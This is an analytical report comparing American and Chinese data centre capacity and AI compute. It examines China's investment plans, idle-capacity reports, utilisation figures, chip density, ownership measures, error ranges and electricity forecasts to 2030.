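Much of the state's building follows "Eastern Data, Western Compute", a policy that China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), announced in 2021. According to Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*, the policy calls for ten computing hubs across eight regions, at a cost of up to 400 billion yuan. Western data centres should take energy-intensive jobs that can wait, while eastern ones handle work that needs an instant response.

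The savings on electricity can be large. Prices are as low as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour for some western solar power and as high as 0.43 yuan in parts of the east, according to *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, an article in The Strategist, which is published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank. A data centre drawing a steady 100 MW uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, so paying the lowest price instead of the highest would save it 210 million yuan a year, or about $31 million.

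The policy also led local governments to compete by offering developers subsidies, cheap rent and tax breaks. Shaanxi province, which had not been chosen as a hub, built 22 large data centres in the hope of becoming one. China's president, Xi Jinping, later asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and new energy vehicles.

Totals for the policy are easy to inflate. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* puts announced investment in the hubs at almost 75% of the expected 400 billion yuan, but notes that some of these projects have not broken ground. The Strategist credits the policy with 633 large data centres by 2024. Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*, gives the same number for all of China in 2023, only a year into the policy, so many of those sites must have predated the policy or been outside the hubs.

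### The 2 trillion yuan plan

In June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of them, and local suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips. The money would come mainly from government bonds and state funds. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the plan was still in early discussion and that it excluded spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent.

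Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that in January 2025 officials had already projected 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years. The two figures may not cover the same spending, because the earlier one was for the total investment that new guidelines would bring about, whereas Bloomberg's excludes private firms. Trivium also calls the sum "peanuts", since it comes to about $60 billion a year and the largest American cloud companies expect to spend $760 billion in 2026 alone.

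Other official totals cover different things. The Hangzhou government's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026) reports the ministry's plan of September 2026, and its 3.8 trillion yuan includes communications networks. *China Projects 4 Trillion RMB Investment in Computing Power Network by 2030*, from the minor website 0dev, attributes a figure of 4 trillion yuan to the NDRC. Bloomberg's sources put spending on data centres and the power grid together at 5 trillion yuan or more. The Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026) gives $5 trillion, several times Bloomberg's figure, for a wider programme that also includes water, logistics and underground pipes. Adding any of these totals together would count some projects twice.

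None of them converts easily into gigawatts either. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networks and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. At those prices, $295 billion would buy 7.8 GW with servers or 24.6 GW without them. Chinese construction is cheaper, so both numbers should be higher, but the total depends mostly on how much of the money is spent on chips.

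### Capacity that estimates miss

Unlisted owners are probably the largest cause of undercounting in lists based on company accounts. Undercounting is made worse by language, since most primary sources are in Chinese and many are local. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes a 5 billion yuan data centre in Jiashan, a little-known county next to Shanghai, whose first phase provides 15 EFLOPS. If that is a 16-bit figure, it equals about 15,000 H100s. With Huawei's 910C chips, the site would need around 30 MW of IT power, far too little to stand out in a satellite search. A hundred sites like it would provide 1,500 EFLOPS, over two thirds of the official national total for June 2026.

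Military and security use is harder to allow for. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, examined government documents from Xinjiang, the north-western region where the authorities run mass surveillance of Uyghurs and other minorities. It found that a subsidiary of China Telecom operates at least four data centres there, has contracts with a sanctioned paramilitary organisation, and serves customers designated as military or intelligence agencies.

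A site list could include all four data centres without showing how much of their capacity these customers use. The national total in gigawatts would then be right, but the split between civilian and military use would be unknown. A data centre that the army built for itself could be missing from the list, and there is no public basis for estimating how many exist.

Counts of leading AI chips also leave out processors and graphics cards too weak to fall under export controls. One contract in the C4ADS study, for tracking students at a vocational school, specified American hardware of this kind. Such hardware adds little computing power, but it matters for measuring China's capacity for surveillance.

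### Capacity that exists mostly on paper

Some published counts mix finished data centres with unfinished ones. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the think tank SCSP, combines centres that China had built by mid-2024 with those it had only announced. Che's *Tech war* cites a government-backed consultancy's figure of more than 250 data centres "built or under construction" in June 2024.

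Many announced projects came to nothing. Sixth Tone reports that developers announced over 500 between late 2023 and early 2024. Developing Telecoms, citing 2025 Reuters figures, reports that the government had licensed at least 7,000 data centres since 2022 and that over 100 projects had been cancelled in 2024 because they were not financially viable. Everlyn and colleagues track just over 1,000 facilities, so most of the other licences must be for very small sites, projects that never opened, or data centres missing from their list.

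In July 2026, officials in Shatian, a small town in Guangdong, announced a 100 billion yuan computing park on a barren island, to be finished by 2030. A tracker that counted the park at its full planned size would be relying on the town government's forecast that its own project will succeed.

Local officials want large projects because these raise local economic output and improve the officials' political standing. An employee of a Chinese chip start-up told Che that these officials give little thought to how a data centre will operate once it is built. National policy has encouraged this to some extent. Tao (2025) writes in *China's AI compute centers* that the central government has endorsed building "moderately ahead" of demand, and that more than 30 cities are developing AI computing centres.

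Counting existing chips may overstate what they can do. An Lin, a research director at Alibaba Cloud, distinguishes true clusters of 10,000 chips from two inferior kinds. In a "fake" cluster, a company's 10,000 chips are spread across several data centres, with a few hundred or a few thousand in each. In a "pseudo" cluster, all the chips are in one building but can't work together on a single large model. All three have the same H100e if the chips are the same.

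Mismatched chips further reduce usable capacity. State-backed projects often have to use domestic hardware, and a former manager at the AI company SenseTime told Che that domestic chips run only certain models. Customers who want foreign models need Nvidia chips and can't use those centres.

The errors don't cancel out, because they affect different figures. Omitting owners mostly lowers the count of operating gigawatts, while abandoned projects inflate pipeline totals. An empty hall may be correctly listed as installed capacity, but it will inflate an estimate of computing power if an analyst assumes it is full of chips.

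### Reports of idle data centres

Warnings of a glut began in 2024. That April, Shan Zhiguang of the State Information Center, a government research body, said that many places were building to suit their suppliers' sales plans instead of demand. By September, renting Nvidia chips in the cloud cost less in China than in the United States, although American export controls should have made them scarce.

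The best measurement from that period comes from the magazine TMTPost, which estimated that Chinese AI computing centres offered 1.7 billion card-hours in the first half of 2024 (one card-hour is one AI chip available for one hour) and that customers used 560 million of them, or about a third. The total equals roughly 390,000 chips available around the clock. Caijing estimated that China added a million AI chips in 2024 alone, so TMTPost's figure probably doesn't cover the whole country.

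Reports in 2025 were more dramatic but less precise. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) summarises a March investigation by MIT Technology Review, which cited Chinese news outlets as saying that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were unused. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust*, which covers the same investigation, adds that many centres were out of date before they were fully running. In a July article carried by Malay Mail (2025), Reuters reported that the state planner was assessing data centres nationwide after thousands of centres backed by local governments had caused a glut, and put utilisation as low as 20 to 30%.

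The Strategist repeated the range of 20 to 30% for some western data centres in 2026. Since the range is identical, it may well come from the 2025 reporting, in which case it is not new evidence. The article also equates 200 EFLOPS with El Capitan, although that is over a hundred times the machine's TOP500 score, so its numbers need checking. More usefully, it explains that western sites struggle because many lack skilled staff, local customers and the fibre-optic cables needed to move large amounts of data quickly.

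Everlyn and colleagues, using evidence from September 2026, agree that vacancy is high and that developers compete heavily on price. But they call "China is empty" a lazy assumption, because companies are building and filling AI data centres very quickly.

### How a glut and a shortage can coexist

Much of China's vacant data centre space is unsuited to AI. Everlyn and colleagues describe an industry that developed "retail-first", serving many small customers, whereas American developers had long built huge campuses for a few tenants. A hall with 1,000 empty standard racks has a nominal 2.5 MW of IT power, enough for only 18 of Nvidia's 72-chip cabinets, and its cooling was probably not designed for them.

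A country's average vacancy rate can mislead. Suppose a country has 20 GW of older data centres that are 60% full and 5 GW of AI data centres that are 98% full. Its overall vacancy rate is 32%, which looks like a severe glut, but an AI company would find only 0.1 GW of suitable capacity.

Chips are also in short supply, so a suitable hall may stay empty. In 2023, companies and local governments with little technical experience bought AI chips hoping for a quick profit, and many ended up in scattered, badly run centres. One industry insider told TMTPost, "We didn't even know there were so many GPUs in the country."

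Timing made the glut of 2024 worse. TMTPost reported that only about 10% of the AI models Chinese regulators had approved by October were still in active training, though ChinaTalk notes that the magazine gave no source. User demand was rising quickly but from a low base. Baidu's daily use grew from 250 billion tokens in May 2024 to a trillion in August. Some technical experts expected the surplus to last only until mid-2025. The sharp rise in technology companies' spending in 2026 suggests that they were roughly right about AI capacity, even if the older halls are still half empty.

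The government has tried to reduce the waste. In 2024, the NDRC stopped approving energy quotas for new data centres, with possible exceptions for sites using Huawei chips in the eight hub regions. Some cities also changed their tenders. Dezhou, in Shandong, required the winning bidder for one centre to run it for at least five years and earn a minimum revenue from computing. Schaefer writes in *Forum* that the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 would use a national network to send work to underused data centres.

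### Is the official 71.4% compatible with these reports?

The ministry's utilisation rate of 71.4% for June 2026 is probably the share of racks in use. Most reports of idle capacity measure something else or don't define their terms, so the ministry's figure may not contradict reports of data centres that are 20 or 30% used.

| Reported rate | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 2024 | Processor use on privately held servers |
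| 33% | First half of 2024 | Card-hours used, out of card-hours delivered |
| Under 60% | 2024 | Racks in use, out of all racks |
| 20% or more | Early 2025 | Newly built computing resources in use, undefined |
| 20–30% | 2025 | Utilisation at the worst centres, undefined |
| 71.4% | June 2026 | Probably racks in use, out of all racks |

Two correct utilisation rates can differ widely. In 2024, companies had filled nearly 60% of racks, but customers used a third of the available card-hours. If the same ratio held in 2026, a rack rate of 71.4% would mean that customers used about 39% of card-hours. The true share is probably higher because demand for AI has grown so much, but the official rate doesn't show whether it is.

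The national average can also be high when some sites are mostly empty. If 23% of the country's racks were in data centres that were only 25% full, and the rest were in data centres that were 85% full, the average would still be 71.4%. The official rate is therefore compatible with severe vacancy in parts of the west, but it would be hard to reconcile with the claim that most Chinese data centres are empty.

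Some English-language accounts misreport the official target, which is to fill at least 60% of racks. Sixth Tone describes it as getting 60% of data centres "online", and The Strategist at one point describes it as a 60% increase in utilisation.

### Reconstructing a project from tenders

Official documents can sometimes reveal projects that site lists miss. In July 2025, Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* used investment approvals, tenders and company filings to piece together plans for a group of data centres in China's western deserts. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* gives more details. Local governments in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai had approved 39 projects in the last quarter of 2024. Companies planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, with about 70% of the computing power in a single compound.

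An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so on paper the chips would provide about 115,000 H100e. They would need around 167 MW of IT power, and their 114 EFLOPS would have been 14% of the official national total for June 2025.

Evidence of progress on the projects was more limited. By June 2025, at least seven of the 39 had begun construction or won contracts for AI computing services. Bloomberg journalists visited Yiwu, a county in the Gobi Desert, and confirmed that building was under way. Eight data centre operators there ignored or refused interview requests, or agreed and then cancelled. The Xinjiang government and the ministry did not respond.

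Bloomberg found no evidence that anyone had obtained the chips, and the documents did not explain how companies would buy them when they could not legally import them without a US licence. US officials estimated that only about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips were in China. That looks low beside CNAS's estimate of 140,000 for 2024 smuggling alone, but people familiar with the US investigations doubted that any smuggling network could deliver over 100,000 chips to one area.

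The investigation established that local authorities had approved the projects and that some construction had started, but not that the computing capacity existed. Some of the coverage soon dropped this distinction. Asia Business Daily's headline, *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*, presents a planned purchase as a completed one, although the article itself questions whether China can get the chips at all.

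The planned hardware may also have changed since the 2024 approvals. Tao reports that guidelines in late 2025 required data centres with government support to use only domestic chips and to replace foreign ones in projects already under way. If the Xinjiang projects received such support, the chips listed in their approvals are out of date.

### Secrecy in the United States

The US government publishes no national total for computing capacity, and its official data on data centres' electricity use are only beginning to improve. In March 2026, the EIA launched pilot surveys of 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the Northern Virginia area (EIA, 2026). The agency's head, Tristan Abbey, described data centres as a part of the economy "that we don't have a lot of visibility into", as Kearney reported for Reuters.

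The pilots are voluntary, and each company has to report on only one data centre, as Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) complained. The agency planned to finish them by the end of September 2026 and then develop a mandatory national survey. An earlier survey of a related industry, cryptocurrency mining, started under emergency powers in 2024 and was halted.

American developers also hide individual projects. Quartz (2026) reports that they buy land through shell companies that hide the buyer's identity, and use options to secure plots before any public review. They often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states and found that in most of them officials had signed NDAs and dealt with apparent shell companies.

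State-level evidence suggests that non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) are routine in US data centre projects. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and a colleague found them in at least 25 of 31 Virginia projects, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). Wisconsin Watch found them in four of seven major projects in Wisconsin, including a $1 billion Meta data centre that officials in Beaver Dam, a city of 16,000 people, kept hidden for more than a year. Companies and officials say they need the agreements to protect trade secrets and negotiate freely.

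Public records requests can uncover some of this. Spotlight PA (2026) used them to find at least eight non-disclosure agreements that Pennsylvania officials had signed. In August 2026, the state's governor banned such agreements at the agencies he oversees, and legislators in several other states have proposed bans.

### What can still be learned in each country

Secrecy around American data centres is strongest before a project gets local approval. After that, developers usually have to file building, water and air quality permits, and many local governments put these online. Air permits are especially useful for estimating capacity because nearly every data centre has diesel backup generators. The permit lists their number and size, which operators often choose to match the site's peak power. Some of the largest AI data centres have far less backup power than they use, so this method can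 underestimate their capacity.

Chinese local governments often publicise a project early and give an impressive total, but it is harder to find out what happens next. Epoch AI was still able to use a local government notice to date a building at Huawei's Horinger campus. According to the notice, the building completed its acceptance filing around 23 September 2026, and Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing servers.

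| Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Does the project exist? | Often secret until local approval | Often announced early, sometimes never built |
| How much power can it supply? | Permits, utility documents, satellite images | Mostly satellite images, some local notices |
| Which chips does it contain? | Company statements, or inference from sales | Tenders and approvals, or inference from sales |
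| Who uses it? | Often secret | Often secret |
| What is the national computing total? | No official figure | Official figure without a list of facilities |

An outsider can therefore check a large American site much more thoroughly than a Chinese one, once the developer has filed its permits. For smaller sites the difference is less clear, because permit rules vary between American localities and few researchers have the time to read thousands of applications. In both countries, the contracts that show how much of a rented data centre each AI company uses are usually private.

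## Comparing the United States and China under different measures

The United States leads China on most measures of data centre capacity, by a factor of between about two and more than seven, but China has far more headroom. Each row of the table below takes both countries' figures from a single source, so each comparison uses one method. The AI compute row comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and domestic production to estimate where AI chips have ended up since 2022.

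| Measure | Date | Unit | United States | China | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average draw | 2026 report | GW | 29.2 | 8.5 | US leads 3.4 to 1 | IDCA |
| Installed capacity | Late 2026 | GW | 56 | 24 | US leads 2.3 to 1 | Everlyn and colleagues |
| AI compute, by location | 2022 to 2026 | Share of world total | 72% | 10% | US leads 7.2 to 1 | Epoch AI |
| Headroom at 6.25% of national electricity | 2026 report | GW of average draw | 1.2 | 58.9 | China leads by 57.7 GW | IDCA (US figure reconstructed) |

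Headroom in the two countries should be compared as a difference rather than a ratio. Dividing China's 58.9 by the American 1.2 gives 49, but small changes in the data would make the American figure negative and the ratio meaningless.

The ratio for average draw is the least reliable of the three, because IDCA's figure for China, 74.4 TWh, is probably too low. It may cover only a category called "internet data services". China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026) reports official data showing that this category used 49.4 TWh in the first half of 2026, 44% more than a year earlier. That implies 34.3 TWh in the first half of 2025 and, if use rose steadily, between 69 and 84 TWh for all of 2025, a range that includes IDCA's figure. The National Energy Administration's count for all computing centres was 170 TWh, or an average of 19.4 GW, which would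 cut the American lead in average draw to 1.5 to 1.

Numbers of sites are a worse basis for comparison because published counts conflict. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the number of data centres in the United States at 5,427, more than ten times the number in any other country. That implies fewer than 543 in China, but Everlyn and colleagues have mapped over 1,000 there.

Even figures from a single source can measure different things. Goldman Sachs put American data centre demand at 31 GW in 2025 and Chinese data centre capacity at about 30 GW. Capacity is normally much higher than demand, so these similar figures don't show that the two countries are level.

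### Compute per megawatt

The American lead is three times as large in AI compute as in installed capacity, so a gigawatt in the United States supports much more AI compute on average. Two sites for which Epoch AI has estimated both power and chips help to explain why:

Huawei Horinger: 81,000 H100e / 170 MW of IT power = 476 H100e per MW

Google Omaha: 199,000 H100e / 237 MW of IT power = 840 H100e per MW

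Omaha has about 1.8 times as much compute per megawatt as Horinger. Epoch AI also gives dates for the separate buildings at both sites, so compute per megawatt can be calculated for each building.

| Site and building | Start of operation | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omaha 1 | April 2024 | 79 | 40,000 | 510 |
| Omaha 2 | November 2024 | 79 | 48,000 | 610 |
| Horinger 1 | June 2025 | 42 | 19,000 | 450 |
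| Horinger 4 and 5 | May and August 2026 | 128 | 62,000 | 480 |
| Omaha 3 | June 2026 | 79 | 111,000 | 1,410 |
| Omaha 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 | 304,000 | 3,850 |
| Horinger 6 | February 2028 (projected) | 135 | 37,000 | 270 |
| Omaha 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 | 401,000 | 5,080 |

The main cause is the chips. Huawei's buildings from 2026 have slightly less compute per megawatt than the one Google opened in April 2024. Google has since moved to newer versions of its AI chip, the TPU, while American export controls have kept Huawei behind in speed and efficiency, according to Cottier and Bye. If the projections are right, Omaha as a whole will have 5.7 times Horinger's density in 2028.

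Epoch AI projects that Horinger's density will fall because it expects the next building there to use a new Huawei chip, the Ascend 950DT. Epoch's figures imply that each 950DT counts as about 0.49 H100e, compared with 0.76 for the 910C, and needs nearly 1,800 watts. The new chip isn't necessarily worse at every task, because H100e doesn't account for memory or networking.

Cooling widens the gap between the two sites from a ratio of 1.8 to 2.0. If each site has the IEA's average PUE for its country, they have 324 and 646 H100e per megawatt of facility power. The rest of the national difference could come from American data centres devoting more of their capacity to AI, or from Chinese sites with even slower chips. Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei, which Epoch AI believes is full of H20s, has only 189 H100e per megawatt of IT power.

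None of these densities is precise. If the power estimate for Horinger is right, Cottier and Bye's 90% range for its compute works out to 212 to 829 H100e per megawatt, and the upper end is almost as high as Omaha's average.

However, national data show the same pattern as the two sites. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* ("US alone takes over 70% of global AI compute, rapidly widening the gap with China"; 何, 2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power. The average chip in China is therefore about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere.

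### Location, ownership and use

A country's compute footprint depends on whether compute is counted by location, ownership or use. The cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor is Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) treats ownership and use separately, with a dataset for each.

The American lead over China is about twice as large when AI compute is counted by owner rather than by location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. The ratio is about 14 to 1, even without counting smaller American owners.

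The 5% figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI added to its ownership data on 30 April 2026. Chinese companies had openly bought roughly one million H100e, and Epoch AI's median estimate is that another 660,000 were smuggled. Together these make up about 8% of a world total of 20 million, which lowers the ratio to around 9 to 1. Some Chinese-owned chips may still be missing, because Epoch AI bases its estimate of Nvidia sales to China largely on chips made for the Chinese market. That estimate would not include standard chips that a Chinese company's subsidiary bought for a site abroad.

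The gap is smaller when measured by who uses the compute. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have access to 2.8 million H100e, or 14% of the world total, including about a million they rent abroad. If Americans used all the rest, their lead would be 6 to 1. The actual lead is smaller because European, Japanese and other companies use some of it.

| Definition | United States | China | Ratio |
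|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 72% | 10% | 7 to 1 |
| Ownership, without smuggled chips | 71% (five companies) | Just over 5% | 14 to 1 |
| Ownership, with smuggled chips | 71% (five companies) | About 8% | 9 to 1 |
| Use | At most 86% | 14% | At most 6 to 1 |

Including the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad raises China's total much more in H100e than in gigawatts. Everlyn and colleagues expect the data centre capacity that Chinese cloud companies lease abroad to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 GW, which implies just under 2 GW now. Adding that to the 24 GW inside China raises China's total by about 8% and lowers the American lead from 2.3 times to about 2.2 times. Adding the million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates are rented abroad raises the 1.8 million inside China by 57%.

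Part of this difference comes from what each source counts. Everlyn and colleagues' lease figure excludes hundreds of thousands of chips that Chinese companies rent from Western cloud providers. But the chips abroad are also newer. A million H100 equivalents would need less than 1 GW of IT power at the density of Nvidia's GB200, compared with over 2 GW at Horinger's.

Chips in transit are hard to assign to a country under any definition. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland. That is equal to a third of ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China. A customs analyst may treat Hong Kong as a separate territory and exclude them, while someone counting purchases may include them even though they are not in use until they are installed.

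Where compute is located is the natural measure for comparing pressure on power grids. Who uses it is more relevant to comparing which country's companies can train and run the best AI models, but use is the least well measured. Epoch AI's data on users cover five leading AI developers, not countries.

### Shares of world compute since March 2025

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gave what were for some time the most detailed public estimates of country shares. Its dataset covers about 500 systems, each of which had, when it began operating, at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer. In March 2025, the United States hosted around 75% of the computing power in the dataset and China 15%.

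The dataset compiled by Pilz and colleagues covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They think its country shares are broadly representative, partly because they checked the shares against other data, but they warn that adding one system could change the distribution significantly. Coverage was uneven even among American companies, with about half of Meta's capacity found and none of Apple's. China's share in the dataset rose from 20% in early 2019 to about 40% in early 2022, but they were unsure whether the rise was real or a result of missing data.

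Unequal coverage of the two countries would distort the ratio. If the dataset included 20% of American capacity but only 10% of China's, the true American lead would be 2.5 to 1 instead of 5 to 1. If the percentages were reversed, it would be 10 to 1. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used Epoch AI's later cluster data, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because of limited coverage and opacity. They left China out of their chart of planned clusters.

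The choice of number format also affects the paper's comparison. In 16-bit calculations, American systems had 4.8 times the performance of Chinese ones. In H100e, the totals were 850,000 and 110,000, a ratio of 7.7, although the paper rounds this up to "almost 9 times". The ratios differ because Pilz and colleagues divided each system's speed in the shortest format its chips support by the H100's 8-bit speed. A chip with no 8-bit mode therefore counts for half as much as it would in a 16-bit comparison, and such chips must have been more common in the Chinese systems.

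These shares are now mainly of historical interest. Epoch AI's customs-based estimates put the American share of compute acquired since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, and 何 reports that the United States acquired 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. China's apparent fall from 15% to 10% may be due to the change of method, since a list of known clusters and a record of chip shipments have different gaps. But the American lead appears to be growing, because the country's share of new compute is higher than its share since 2022.

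Chip production supports that conclusion. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei's chips will provide about one twenty-fifth of the computing power of Nvidia's in 2026. Some of Nvidia's chips will reach China, but American companies buy far more of them.

### Combining the errors

An error in either country's total changes the ratio between them, so the ratio is less certain than either total. Suppose the American total could be wrong by a factor of *a* in either direction and the Chinese total by a factor of *b*. If the errors are independent, the ratio could be wrong by a factor of

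exp(√((ln *a*)² + (ln *b*)²))

A reasonable range for AI compute inside the United States at the end of 2025 is 12 to 17 million H100e. The lower end is 72% of Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million, and the upper end is 15 to 20% above 72% of the 20 million that ChinaTalk cites. For China, ChinaTalk's estimates run from 1.15 to 3.0 million. On a logarithmic scale, where half and double are equally far from the starting value, the midpoints are 14.3 million and 1.86 million, so the central ratio is 7.7. The American total could be wrong by a factor of 1.19 and the Chinese one by 1.62, so the ratio could be wrong by a factor of 1.67.

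| Measure | United States | China | Central ratio | Range if errors are independent | Widest possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average draw (GW) | 29.2–35.7 | 8.5–19.4 | 2.5 | 1.6–3.8 | 1.5–4.2 |
| Installed capacity (GW) | 48–64 | 24–40 | 1.8 | 1.3–2.4 | 1.2–2.7 |
| AI compute by location (million H100e) | 12–17 | 1.15–3.0 | 7.7 | 4.6–12.8 | 4.0–14.8 |

The last column pairs the highest American figure with the lowest Chinese one, and the lowest American figure with the highest Chinese one. The ranges for average draw come from IDCA, the Energy Institute and the National Energy Administration. For installed capacity, the Chinese range runs from Everlyn and colleagues' 24 GW to the 40 GW that Rystad Energy expects at the end of 2026, while the American range is based on an assumed error of about 15% either way. Most of these ranges are spreads between published estimates, not statistical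 intervals, so the true values could be outside them.

Most of the uncertainty in the ratio of American to Chinese compute comes from the estimate of the Chinese total, so better American data would improve the comparison very little. If the American total were exactly 14.3 million H100e, the ratio would still range from 4.8 to 12.4. Knowing the Chinese total exactly instead would narrow the range to between 6.5 and 9.2.

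Errors that affect both countries equally cancel out in the ratio between them. If a tracker overestimates every building's power by 20%, both totals are too high but the ratio doesn't change. This is a good reason to prefer a ratio from one source over one that combines an American figure from one organisation with a Chinese figure from another. Opacity doesn't cancel out, because it affects the two countries differently.

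### How much hidden capacity would change the ranking

China would need another 32 GW to match the American total for installed capacity. Suppose it already has that much in AI data centres that nobody has listed. At Horinger's density, they would contain

32,000 MW × 476 H100e per MW = 15.2 million H100e

That is about eight times ChinaTalk's count for chips inside China and at least three quarters of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It would take 20 million of Huawei's 910C chips, over 20 times as many as Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. Chip supply limited China's stock at the end of 2025 to roughly 3.9 million H100e, only 2.1 million more than ChinaTalk counted. A hidden AI fleet of this size is therefore not credible.

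The calculation assumes that the 32 GW is IT power, that hidden sites contain only AI equipment, that they are as dense as Horinger, and that the American total is complete. Some of these assumptions make the required number of chips too high. The table below shows the results of changing them, using the IEA's PUE for China and Rystad Energy's estimate that 39% of Chinese capacity serves AI and high-performance computing.

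| Assumption about the hidden 32 GW | H100e needed |
|---|---|
| IT power, all for AI | 15.2 million |
| Facility power, all for AI | 10.4 million |
| IT power, 39% for AI | 5.9 million |
| Facility power, 39% for AI | 4.0 million |

Even the lowest result is nearly twice the 2.1 million H100e that could plausibly be missing from the count. Chips acquired in 2026 would narrow the gap, but American capacity has also grown since then. Any American sites not on the lists would widen the gap.

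Electricity use is a better test for hidden data centres full of ordinary servers, which chip supply doesn't reveal. At a load factor of 48%, China's official figure of 170 TWh for 2025 implies about 40 GW of installed capacity. That is 16 GW more than Everlyn and colleagues list, so ordinary Chinese data centres missing from their list could account for half of the 32 GW gap. But the same conversion also raises the American total. The Energy Institute's figure of 313 TWh for 2025 implies 74 GW, so the United States would still lead by 1.8 to 1. Unlisted data centres make the size of the American lead in gigawatts uncertain, but there is no good evidence that they reverse it.

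The United States' lead in AI compute is more certain when compute is counted by location. The United States has about 14.4 million H100 equivalents and China 1.8 million, so hidden Chinese sites would need to hold 12.6 million, seven times China's known stock, for China to match the United States.

Rented chips could change the ranking by use more easily, because a chip that a Chinese company rents in the United States adds to one side and subtracts from the other. If all the rentals were in the United States, the totals would be equal at

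(14.4 − 1.8) / 2 = 6.3 million H100e

This figure is below King's implausibly high upper limit of 9 million for Chinese rentals worldwide, but more than three times the top of ChinaTalk's range. Rentals are therefore very unlikely to reverse the ranking.

Legal exports could reduce the ratio more than any plausible hidden stock would. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) considered selling China three million H200s in 2026. That would add three million H100e, more than China could make in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, and raise the stock inside the country from 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100e. Beijing has so far not approved large-scale imports, according to the report that Crawford relays.

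### Forecasts for 2030

Forecasts of how much electricity Chinese data centres will use in 2030 range from Rystad Energy's 289 TWh to the National Energy Administration's 800 TWh. Wood Mackenzie forecast 479 TWh in July 2025 and raised its forecast to 774 TWh about a year later. China Daily introduces the 774 TWh figure as coming from "a newly released industry report", but that report is Wood Mackenzie's, so the figure is not independent of the earlier forecast.

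To find out why they differ, each forecast can be split into a starting point and a growth rate:

use in 2030 = use in 2025 × (1 + annual growth)⁵

| Forecast | Use in 2025 (TWh) | Annual growth | Use in 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rystad Energy | 121 | 19% | 289 |
| Wood Mackenzie, 2025 | 218 | 17% | 479 |
| Wood Mackenzie, 2026 | 207 | 30% | 774 |
| National Energy Administration | 170 | 36% | 800 |

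Some of these inputs are not published and are worked out from other figures. Rystad Energy's growth rate of 19% a year puts data centre use in 2025 at about 121 TWh, close to the 124 TWh implied by its estimate that data centres account for 1.2% of national demand. Wood Mackenzie's Flowers and Thompson gave growth of around 17% a year for the company's earlier forecast, and working back from 479 TWh at that rate gives 218 TWh in 2025. For Wood Mackenzie's later forecast, China Daily reports that data centres' share of national electricity will triple to 6%, which implies a share of 2% now, or about 207 TWh.

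Wood Mackenzie's earlier forecast was higher than Rystad Energy's entirely because it started from about 80% more electricity use, as it assumed slightly slower growth. The increase from 479 to 774 TWh is due entirely to faster assumed growth, since the starting point hardly changed. Assumptions about total electricity demand explain almost none of these differences, because the shares in both firms' latest forecasts imply national consumption of about 12,600 to 12,900 TWh in 2030.

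Some of the difference also comes from what each estimate counts. Rystad Energy counts only projects already announced and expects more to follow, so its forecast is closer to a minimum than a best guess. Wood Mackenzie's starting point is above even the official count of computing centres, which suggests that it includes more small server rooms or assumes higher consumption at each site.

Recent growth supports the higher forecasts. Electricity use by internet data services was 44% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, a faster rate than in any of the four forecasts. However, one year's growth is weak evidence about the next four years, and this category may be growing faster than the sector as a whole.

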